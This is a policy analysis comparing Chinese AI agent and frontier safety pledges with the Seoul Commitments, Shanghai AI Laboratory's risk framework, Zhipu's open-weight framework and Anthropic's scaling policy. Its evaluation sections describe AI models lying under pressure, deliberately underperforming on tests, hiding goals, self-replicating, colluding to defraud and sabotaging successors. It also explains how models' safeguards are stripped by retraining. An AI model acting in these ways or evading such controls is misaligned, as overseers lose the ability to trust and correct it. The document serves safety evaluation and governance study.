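8. Share the benefits of the technology widely.

The first three cover trust, interconnection and interoperability, the same themes as the title of the July initiative. The companies were therefore supporting the government's plans for the agent industry as well as its call for self-discipline.

The fourth measure is the most relevant to frontier risks. According to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the founders promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and set up circuit breakers (异常熔断) that trip when something abnormal happens. For example, a breaker might stop an agent that is allowed to pay a phone bill from sending the user's savings to a stranger. The aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control (行为失控).

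A Chinese industry pledge now addresses loss of control again, with more concrete precautions than in 2024. The founders attribute loss of control to technical defects and outside attacks, and the reported terms do not mention a model that pursues goals of its own. A circuit breaker might also help in that case, if the agent could not disable it.

Under the fifth measure, the founders will develop ways to build rules into agents and test whether the agents follow them. IT Home (2026) reports that they also promise to resist the use of agents for "algorithmic squeezing" (算法压榨) and for illegal or semi-legal business. 联合早报 explains algorithmic squeezing as extreme monitoring and control of workers or users for profit, such as using AI to track couriers. Illegal or semi-legal business covers online fraud, ticket scalping and fake web traffic. These harms are very different from the weapons and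 loss-of-control risks that people usually discuss under frontier safety.

The sixth measure gives users the right to know what is going on, to choose, and to have the final say on important matters. The founders also promise to guard against excessive flattery and "cognitive manipulation" by agents, and to give children and older people more protection. Outsiders could test some of this, for instance by giving an agent a shopping task and checking whether it asks for approval before it pays. They would still need to know which matters the company regards as important.

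The remaining measures are mainly meant to make agents more useful and more widely available, and some could make safety harder. The founders want to open-source basic technologies and make it easier to run agents locally, where developers have less control over them. But the plans for connecting agents include clear rules on what each agent may do and who is responsible for it, which could help when agents from several companies work on one task.

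The convention is a voluntary pledge, so ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) overstates it by describing it as an attempt to set national standards. The founders have promised to take the lead in carrying it out and to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

Together, 快科技 and IT Home name 19 of the 20 founders, including CAICT. Ten of these had also signed the 2024 commitments: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine, 360, Honor, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The newcomers include OPPO and Xiaomi, whose phones are an obvious place for agents that operate other apps. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, signed both pledges, and its Douyin unit joined for this one.

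DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI are not among the 19 named founders, and at most one of them could be the twentieth. The convention therefore started without most of China's leading language-model start-ups, although the founders have invited other organisations to take part.

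## How do they differ from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul?

Companies that sign the Seoul Commitments promise to set risk limits in advance and to hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep within those limits. Signatories of the Chinese pledge make neither promise. Much of the remaining content of the two documents overlaps, but the Chinese companies promise more on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases.

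### What companies agreed to in Seoul

The Seoul text has a list of good practices, eight numbered commitments and a few definitions. An online policy archive holds a copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four commitments form a procedure:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider how well their safeguards work as well as what the model can do.
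2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose these thresholds, give examples and monitor how close each model comes.
3. They explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by securing its unreleased weights.
4. They write down what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

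For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to plan and carry out a bank break-in without help. If its new model can do this, the company must add safeguards and then check how much risk remains. If no safeguard works well enough, it must not release the model.

Under the other four commitments, companies agree to keep improving their methods, assign staff and "sufficient resources" to the work, publish how they are carrying it out, and explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold details that would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets, but they should share these with "trusted actors" such as their home government. The original signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

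Seoul signatories still have a lot of freedom. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Under Commitment VIII, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

Neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese pledge mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks, but companies named such dangers in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that tests AI models, reports that every policy METR studied in August 2024 had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

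The Seoul Commitments are also narrower. They apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a limit the Chinese pledge does not have. A developer whose best model trails the leaders could argue that the Seoul Commitments do not require it to do anything yet.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the December 2024 pledge in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). "Weaker" means that the pledge covers the same subject but leaves out an important part of the Seoul commitment. The first nine rows follow the numbered Seoul commitments, and the others come from the opening paragraphs.

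| Seoul Commitments | Chinese pledge of 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the model's life | Manage risk throughout development and deployment | Matched |
| II. Set, explain and monitor thresholds for intolerable risk | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Weaker |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Outline processes and measures for reducing risk | Weaker |
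| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | Nothing similar | Absent |
| V. Keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards | Advance safety research; "continuously improve" | Weaker |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a leader and form a specialist team | Matched |
| VII. Be open about how the company carries out its commitments | Disclose safety measures | Matched |
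| VII. Share sensitive details with trusted actors | Nothing similar | Absent |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Weaker |
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Nothing similar | Absent |
| Use internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | Red-team models before release or update | Weaker |
| Work towards sharing information | Share research findings with the public | Matched |
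| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Secure infrastructure in general | Weaker |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Nothing similar | Absent |
| Help users recognise AI-generated images and sound | Nothing similar | Absent |
| Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Disclose capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Matched |
| Research risks to society; help with the world's problems | Research risks such as bias; help with society's problems | Matched |

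Some of these judgments are debatable, because a Chinese company could write a risk baseline that works exactly like a Seoul threshold. However, the pledge does not require it to do so, or to publish and explain the baseline it chooses.

The Chinese red-teaming commitment is more precise about timing than the Seoul one, but it is rated as weaker because it does not require companies to bring in outside testers or look for severe threats.

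The 2025 revision changes little in this comparison. Companies would promise to share their experience of managing risk and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, which brings the text closer to the Seoul commitments. But CnAISDA's members did not fill any of the gaps marked "absent".

### Where the Chinese companies promise more

Seoul signatories agree to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to prevent theft of their proprietary and unreleased model weights, while the Chinese security promises mainly protect customers and the systems they use. The Seoul text has no equivalent to the promise to encrypt customers' data, and it does not mention poisoned training data, penetration tests or plans for infrastructure incidents.

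This difference suits the Chinese developers, because theft of weights matters less to a company that publishes them, while leaks of business data could put off the banks and factories they want as customers. The Seoul text concentrates on severe risks and also has no equivalent of the Chinese promise to test reliability in fields such as medicine and law.

Only the Chinese pledge mentions open-source releases, but the Seoul Commitments are stricter about them for the most dangerous models. Publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it, so a Seoul signatory would have to apply its risk thresholds to open releases too. If a model stayed below its threshold only because of safeguards that outsiders could quickly remove, a Seoul signatory that took this into account would have to keep the weights private. A Chinese signatory could still publish them under a licence that forbids misuse.

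### Did the Chinese drafters borrow from Seoul?

Singer argues that similar promises and "sometimes identical language" give good reason to believe that Seoul "directly inspired" the Chinese pledge. These are some of the closest phrases:

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese pledge of 2024, in English |
|---|---|---|
| When to manage risk | "across the AI lifecycle" | "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle" |
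| What to tell people about a model | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" |
| What AI should be for | "help address the world's greatest challenges" | "addressing the most pressing challenges faced by society" |

The wording is not identical in any pair, and phrases about life cycles are common in AI policy documents. The similarities in the second and third pairs are more significant, because the two passages in each combine the same ideas in much the same way.

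The order of topics is further evidence that the Chinese pledge drew on the Seoul text. Commitments II to VI follow the same order as Seoul's list of good practices, which runs from red-teaming to security, reporting what models can do, research on risks to society, and using AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. The Chinese pledge omits some items on the Seoul list, such as labels for AI-generated content, and covers security in much more detail.

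English translations can make the texts look closer than they are. In translation, the 2025 revision refers to best practices in "risk identification, assessment, and mitigation", exactly the words used in the fifth Seoul commitment. The Chinese phrase ends with 防控, "prevention and control", so the translator may have chosen a standard English expression or taken it from the Seoul text.

The drafters could also have found these ideas elsewhere. The UK government said in May 2024 that the Seoul Commitments built on earlier ones, including US voluntary commitments and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. CAICT wrote in its December 2024 report on AI risk governance that it had drawn widely on international initiatives, the work of different economies and industry practice. This shows the organisers were studying foreign models at the time, but not which one they followed.

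Singer is probably right that the Chinese drafters used Seoul or a closely related text. However, they appear to have borrowed mostly the list of good practices. They did not adopt the procedure in commitments I to IV, which sets Seoul apart. Elmgren and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they write that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those made in Seoul. Concordia AI more accurately describes the pledges as alike on transparency and safety research, but with more emphasis on critical risk thresholds in Seoul.

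### Why are the red lines missing?

Singer suggests that the difference "could be explained" by the government not wanting to appear to over-regulate a growing industry. This is an inference, as he cites no drafter or official who gave that reason.

In China, the request for Seoul-style thresholds would have come from a ministry's think tank, and companies might have treated it as an early version of a rule. This makes Singer's explanation more convincing, despite the objection that thresholds companies write themselves are hardly heavy regulation.

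The organisers knew about thresholds. When CAICT asked signatories in early 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, according to Concordia AI. CnAISDA, which CAICT helped found that February, called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher who later became one of CnAISDA's leaders, had welcomed the Seoul Commitments and said companies' thresholds should be "interoperable".

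CAICT was therefore willing to support thresholds in a document about global governance two months after it had left them out of a pledge for Chinese companies. This fits Singer's view that the organisers did not want to restrict domestic industry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the signatories' products were too varied for a common red line.

### Chinese companies on the Seoul list

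Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed in May 2024. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the British government's announcement that developers had to align AI with human values. He did not mention thresholds or the promise to hold back a model.

According to Singer, the organisers wanted more Chinese companies to join and approached several before the summit because they considered Chinese participation critical. He does not name these companies or say why they did not join, and he warns against assuming that they were not interested.

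MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, and MLex reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that have agreed to the commitments.

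All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed the Chinese pledge in December 2024. The pledge's other fourteen original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, did not join the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which promised under the Seoul commitments to hold back dangerous models, but neither investor made that promise itself.

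Singer had hoped for more. He pointed out that China often starts its own project before joining an international one. In 2023, for example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from the first AI safety summit. MiniMax and 01.AI followed this pattern by joining the Seoul commitments about six weeks after signing at home, but the largest companies did not.

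MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments three days before the summit at which signatories' published frameworks were due. According to METR, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu had not published frameworks by December 2025.

### Paris, New Delhi and later pledges

No Chinese company appears to have joined the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit or afterwards. In December 2025, METR counted four additions to the original sixteen companies, the same number MLex had reported in February. The British government's page showed no further update in June 2026.

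The Paris summit did not produce a stronger pledge for developers to sign instead. China was among the more than 60 signatories of the final statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. But the statement came from governments and was mainly about developing AI. Concordia AI noted that the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies signed a different document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers as signatories. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) lists the same companies "among others", so a Chinese signatory is possible but unlikely. Time reported that China was "all but absent" from the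 summit, which took place in the week of Chinese New Year.

Signatories in New Delhi promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune (2026) described these as safety commitments, but signatories did not promise to set thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. A Chinese signature would therefore have revealed little about frontier safety.

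In December 2026, several developers agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and no Chinese companies.

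## Has any Chinese developer published a frontier safety framework?

As of December 2026, Zhipu appears to be the only Chinese company that has put its name to a frontier safety framework, and the document it co-wrote makes recommendations to developers in general. No commercial developer in China appears to have published thresholds for its own models and said what it will do when a model reaches them. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which wrote it for other organisations to use. Even if a guideline of this kind contains thresholds and responses, readers can't tell from it whether a particular company will follow them.

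### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory released version 1.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, at the time of the World AI Conference. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI also publishes much of the English-language news about AI safety in China, but its accounts of the framework are not independent.

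The framework builds on the "45-degree law", which the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, had put forward a year earlier. The law holds that safety should advance in proportion to capability, so that equal progress in both makes a 45-degree line on a chart. Concordia AI reported that Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, praised the idea at the 2025 conference as an example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. The framework is not compulsory. Concordia AI calls it a "guideline" for developers of general-purpose models, and the companies that signed the 2024 commitments did not agree to follow it.

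The framework has six steps:

1. **Identification:** list the ways in which a model could cause severe harm.
2. **Thresholds:** set a "yellow line" and a "red line" for each risk.
3. **Analysis:** test the model to find out whether it has crossed either line.
4. **Evaluation:** place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines whether and how it may be released.
5. **Mitigation:** reduce the risk, then assess the model again.
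6. **Governance:** decide who is responsible for all this and how others can check it.

A red line marks an outcome the developer must not accept. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which developed Zhou's idea, presents the yellow line as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while more capable ones would need stricter checks and safeguards.

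Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that applies the framework to real models, describes red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could lead to them. To judge whether a scenario is realistic, the testers consider where people use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model can do (the enabling capability).

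A test score covers only the last of these. The same model might be in the green zone if only vetted hospital researchers can use it and in the yellow zone if anyone can. This makes sense, but a developer that wants to release a model can make optimistic assumptions about who will use it.

The framework covers more than deliberate misuse. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a website on the lab's safety work, divides the risks into four domains:

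- **Misuse:** someone uses a model to do harm.
- **Loss of control:** people gradually stop supervising AI systems, or the systems actively undermine human control.
- **Accidents:** an operator or a model makes a mistake in critical infrastructure, and the failure spreads.
- **Systemic risks:** AI spreads through an economy and society whose institutions are not ready for it.

Loss of control is therefore one of the framework's main subjects, whereas the revised commitments of the same month no longer mention it.

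### From a test result to a required response

In biology, for example, one of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). To assess how close a model is to that line, the framework calls for benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks.

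Suppose a developer finds that its new model is very good at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. This skill is useful to students, but it could also help an inexperienced person get past the failed experiments that would otherwise keep them from making a weapon. The developer then asks whether such a person could get access to the model and whether its safeguards would stop them.

A model belongs in the yellow zone if the scenario is realistic but the model falls short of the red line. The developer must then strengthen its safeguards and control deployment, for example by checking customers' identities, blocking certain questions and answers, and monitoring use. If the model would lower the barrier to obtaining a dangerous pathogen, it belongs in the red zone, and the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

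This procedure is close to the one in the Seoul Commitments, since both link a threshold to a decision not to go ahead. But "must" applies only to a developer that has adopted the framework. The yellow-zone measures in this example also would not work for an open-weight model, because they all require the model to run on servers the developer controls.

### What the tests of 18 models found

The technical report came out alongside the framework. The lab's researchers tested 18 language models, chosen to cover different sizes, generations and types of access. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), and the other ten came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight.

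The researchers first measured the models' general abilities, using software that included Inspect, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. The models' scores differed widely. On GAIA, which tests models on an assistant's tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2%, DeepSeek's R1 50.3% and the smallest Llama model 4.9%. The researchers then tested the models in seven risk areas.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
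|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; knowing about hazards, and refusing to share that knowledge | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
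| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow the assigned one | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
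| Collusion | Working with other AI agents to defraud people | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers tested both ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, to look for differences between them. In two areas, only reasoning models went beyond the green zone into the yellow. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, although all the models were still below the yellow line for cyber offence.

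Taken at face value, the persuasion result put most of the models tested in the yellow zone, where the framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The public could already use all of them, and anyone could download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. But the lab had assessed the models from outside, so the companies did not have to respond to the results.

The biological result is less certain. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. They would need detailed threat modelling to know whether a model's knowledge would actually help an attacker. A cautious developer would probably treat such a model as yellow until it knew more.

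Several other limits affect what the results mean:

- **Choice of models:** The American models included some of the smaller ones in their families, such as o4-mini. The Chinese ones came from only two companies, so the report does not cover Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent or ByteDance. It does not cover Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models either.
- **Date:** The evaluation ended on 10 July 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models.
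- **Definition of the research risk:** The report describes this risk as a model hiding its real goal during development. A good result does not mean that the model would be bad at AI research, which could also be dangerous if it sped up progress beyond what people can supervise.
- **Missing domain:** The seven areas cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risks. None of them tests for accidents in critical infrastructure.

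Even so, the report was a large step for a Chinese institution. Elmgren and colleagues note that China had previously done little work on risks such as deception and the spread of biological and chemical weapons. They also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the lab's work converging with American and British evaluations in subjects and methods. But they consider AI safety work in China much less mature than in the United States.

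### What changed in 2026

The lab has updated the technical report and the framework separately, which makes the version numbers confusing. Version 1.5 (February 2026) is a new edition of the technical report, while version 2.0 (July 2026) is a new edition of the framework.

| | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Seven risk areas, 18 models | Version 1.5: five risk areas, newer models, tests of safeguards |
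| Framework | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0: same six steps, with red lines for cyber, biological, chemical, persuasion and loss-of-control risks |

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) makes the cyber scenarios more complex and studies how language models persuade one another. For uncontrolled research and development, it turns to how agents that expand their own memory and tools can "mis-evolve". For instance, an agent might save a shortcut that worked once and keep using it where it does damage. The report also proposes and tests safeguards, which brings it closer to the framework's mitigation step.

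The new edition leaves out collusion and, more importantly, biological and chemical risks. In 2025, the researchers were least sure of their results on biological and chemical risks and said more work was needed. The lab may have had good reasons to leave these risks out, such as the danger of publishing details, and its website still lists biology and chemistry among the areas it evaluates. But the update does not settle whether most models belong in the yellow zone.

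Version 2.0 of the framework appears to group some of the old risk areas together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists version 2.0's red lines without separate entries for deception, self-replication or AI research. These probably now come under loss of control. According to the paper, the yellow-zone measures include identity checks on users, restrictions on model inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

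The July 2025 finding that no model had crossed a red line may also be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold", though it did not call this threshold a red line.

### Zhipu's framework for open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* came out in November 2026 as a companion to version 2.0. Five of its eight named contributors are from Concordia AI and three are from Zhipu, listed under its international name, Z.AI. The framework takes its red and yellow lines from version 2.0 and adapts the six steps to models that anyone can download.

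Its main argument is that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk by monitoring and blocking users, but the developer of an open model has to assume that anyone might use it, including people able to remove its safeguards. Even if most users lack that skill, one skilled team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

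A developer should therefore test the most dangerous version of its model that someone else could make. To do this, it attacks the model before release, for example by retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests and then measuring what it can do. Tse and colleagues support the need for such tests by citing other researchers, who defeated some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to last longer, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never had, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

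The three zones lead to different releases:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable even if others modify the model |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering the model only on its own servers while it considers publishing the weights |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

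If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the framework relies on others, such as the websites that host models, to limit the damage.

This goes much further than the 2024 commitments, which call only for "appropriate" measures when a company releases a model openly. It outlines what those measures could be and when they would not be enough. It also includes an example from practice, in which Zhipu gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

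The thresholds have some weaknesses, though. The framework recommends an overall judgment that weighs how dangerous a release is against society's ability to withstand the harm, rather than a separate test for each factor. Two careful developers could therefore get the same test results and reach opposite decisions. The framework accepts this, stating that developers will differ in how much risk they tolerate. But outsiders could rarely show that a developer had made the wrong decision.

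Two parts of the framework are also in tension. It asks for stricter thresholds for open models, but it says that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. A release "well below the frontier" would need only light measures. This is reasonable for a weak model, but a company a few months behind the leaders could use the argument for every release, and the best freely available model would keep becoming more dangerous. The framework acknowledges this problem and recommends that developers regularly review how small increases in risk add up, but it does not say what total would be too high.

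The framework also does not analyse how open release affects the risk of loss of control, because the contributors saw no substantial evidence that it makes the risk worse than closed release does. The red lines for loss of control in version 2.0 still apply, so a developer following the framework would have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one. But if a model began copying itself to other machines after its release, the original developer could not switch off other people's copies. This seems reason enough to discuss the risk, even without evidence that it has happened.

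The document's most important limit is that Zhipu has not promised to follow it. It addresses "developers" in general, uses phrases such as "we recommend" and describes itself as a foundation for others to build on. It does not name anyone at Zhipu who can stop a release, or say which test results would put a GLM model in the yellow zone. Zhipu's staff have helped explain what a responsible developer should do, which makes it harder for the company to argue later that it did not know, but this is still weaker than Zhipu having its own policy.

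### Where each company stands

The table covers eight leading developers. "None known" means there is no sign of a published document containing both thresholds and responses. A company may have unpublished internal rules.

| Company | Joined the Seoul Commitments | Own framework by December 2026 | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | No binding one known | Co-wrote the November 2026 recommendations |
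| MiniMax | February 2025 | None known | None known |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | None known | Reported internal tests for frontier risks |
| Alibaba | No | None known | Basic compliance limits, which CAICT has described |
| Tencent | No | None known | None known |
| ByteDance | No | None known | A new safety department |
| Moonshot AI | No | None known | Curbs on cyber offence in Kimi |

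The entries for ByteDance and Moonshot come from Concordia AI's newsletters of October 2026. They suggest that both companies are doing more about safety, but outsiders can't tell from a department or a restriction on one kind of use when the company would hold back a model.

None of the twelve published frontier safety policies on METR's December 2025 list is from a Chinese developer, though the list includes policies from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Tse and colleagues wrote in November that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. If they are right, developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had not done so for their open releases. One of these companies could still have published a more general framework, but a framework from a developer as prominent as DeepSeek would probably have attracted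 much attention.

### Did the Chinese signatories keep their Seoul promise?

Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish a framework, so the other five companies in the table have not broken a promise by not publishing one.

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy around the world. METR's figures support the second point. Twenty companies had signed by then, and METR listed policies from twelve of them. Three of the other eight were Chinese.

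MiniMax and 01.AI still had no known framework almost two years after joining. They joined just before the deadline, which might explain a delay of a few months, but METR lists policies from Nvidia and Magic, which joined at the same time.

Zhipu came closer to meeting the Seoul Commitments. Its November 2026 document appeared about 21 months after the deadline, but it covers much of what they require. It adopts red lines, explains how to test for them and recommends suspending a release that crosses one. The commitments let companies choose their own thresholds, so Zhipu could reasonably use Shanghai AI Laboratory's.

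A Seoul signatory has to explain what it will do itself, but Zhipu's document contains recommendations for all developers, which each can choose whether to follow. On this reading, Elmgren and colleagues' conclusion still held in December 2026, although Zhipu had come much closer than the other two to changing that. It could do so by adopting the recommendations as company policy, stating which results would stop a GLM release and naming the people who make that decision.

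## How do the Chinese documents compare with company frameworks abroad?

The leading American developers name specific dangers, set thresholds for them and describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The 2025 Commitments Framework does none of this, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does all three, and its rule on suspending a dangerous model is stricter, as written, than Anthropic's. However, the American companies wrote their frameworks for their own models, while no commercial developer in China is known to have adopted the laboratory's framework.

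The American frameworks also leave the companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, and in September OpenAI released a model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk.

### Joint codes, company policies and guidelines

Some gaps in the 2025 Commitments Framework exist because it is a joint code. Its 22 signatories are too varied to share one red line, and a joint text can't specify who at Alibaba, for example, may stop a release. The Seoul Commitments, which many companies also signed, are a fairer comparison on these points.

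A company policy covers one firm's models, so it can be much more detailed than the joint Chinese code. It is also easier to weaken, because the firm can rewrite it without asking anyone else, while a Chinese signatory can't change the joint code on its own. However, the code is loose enough that a signatory would rarely need to change it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is as detailed as a company policy, but it is advice to developers in general. Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers do not. The Shanghai framework has more in common with those recommendations than with Anthropic's own plans.

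The Chinese code therefore lacks thresholds partly because of the kind of document it is, but the lack of company policies behind it does make the Chinese commitments less strict. The code does not prevent Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing its own thresholds, as Naver has done in South Korea.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

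- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.
- **Sabotage by AI:** people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
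- **Automated research:** a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep using classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. For the industry, it recommends more broadly that developers make a "strong argument" that neither users nor people who steal the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

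The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve it.

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter about pausing. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. It also provided for interim measures when those safeguards weren't ready, so the rule was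 already somewhat flexible.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. It must delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do all its researchers' work, but can't rule out that the model would sabotage its successors. If a rival with poor safeguards is about to finish a similar model, neither promise applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its change log that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it would be free to do so without a policy.

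When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in the policy itself, is that no single company controls the total risk from AI. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

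One objection is that the promise now lapses during a close race, when a company is under most pressure to cut corners. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the author, who supports the rewrite in a personal capacity, expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". The author pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

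That description of the old policy is fair, but the change still matters. Anthropic would previously have had to rewrite a public rule before going ahead without adequate safeguards. It can now do so under the existing rule if it explains its reasoning. The explanation has some substance, because Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it relies on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs.

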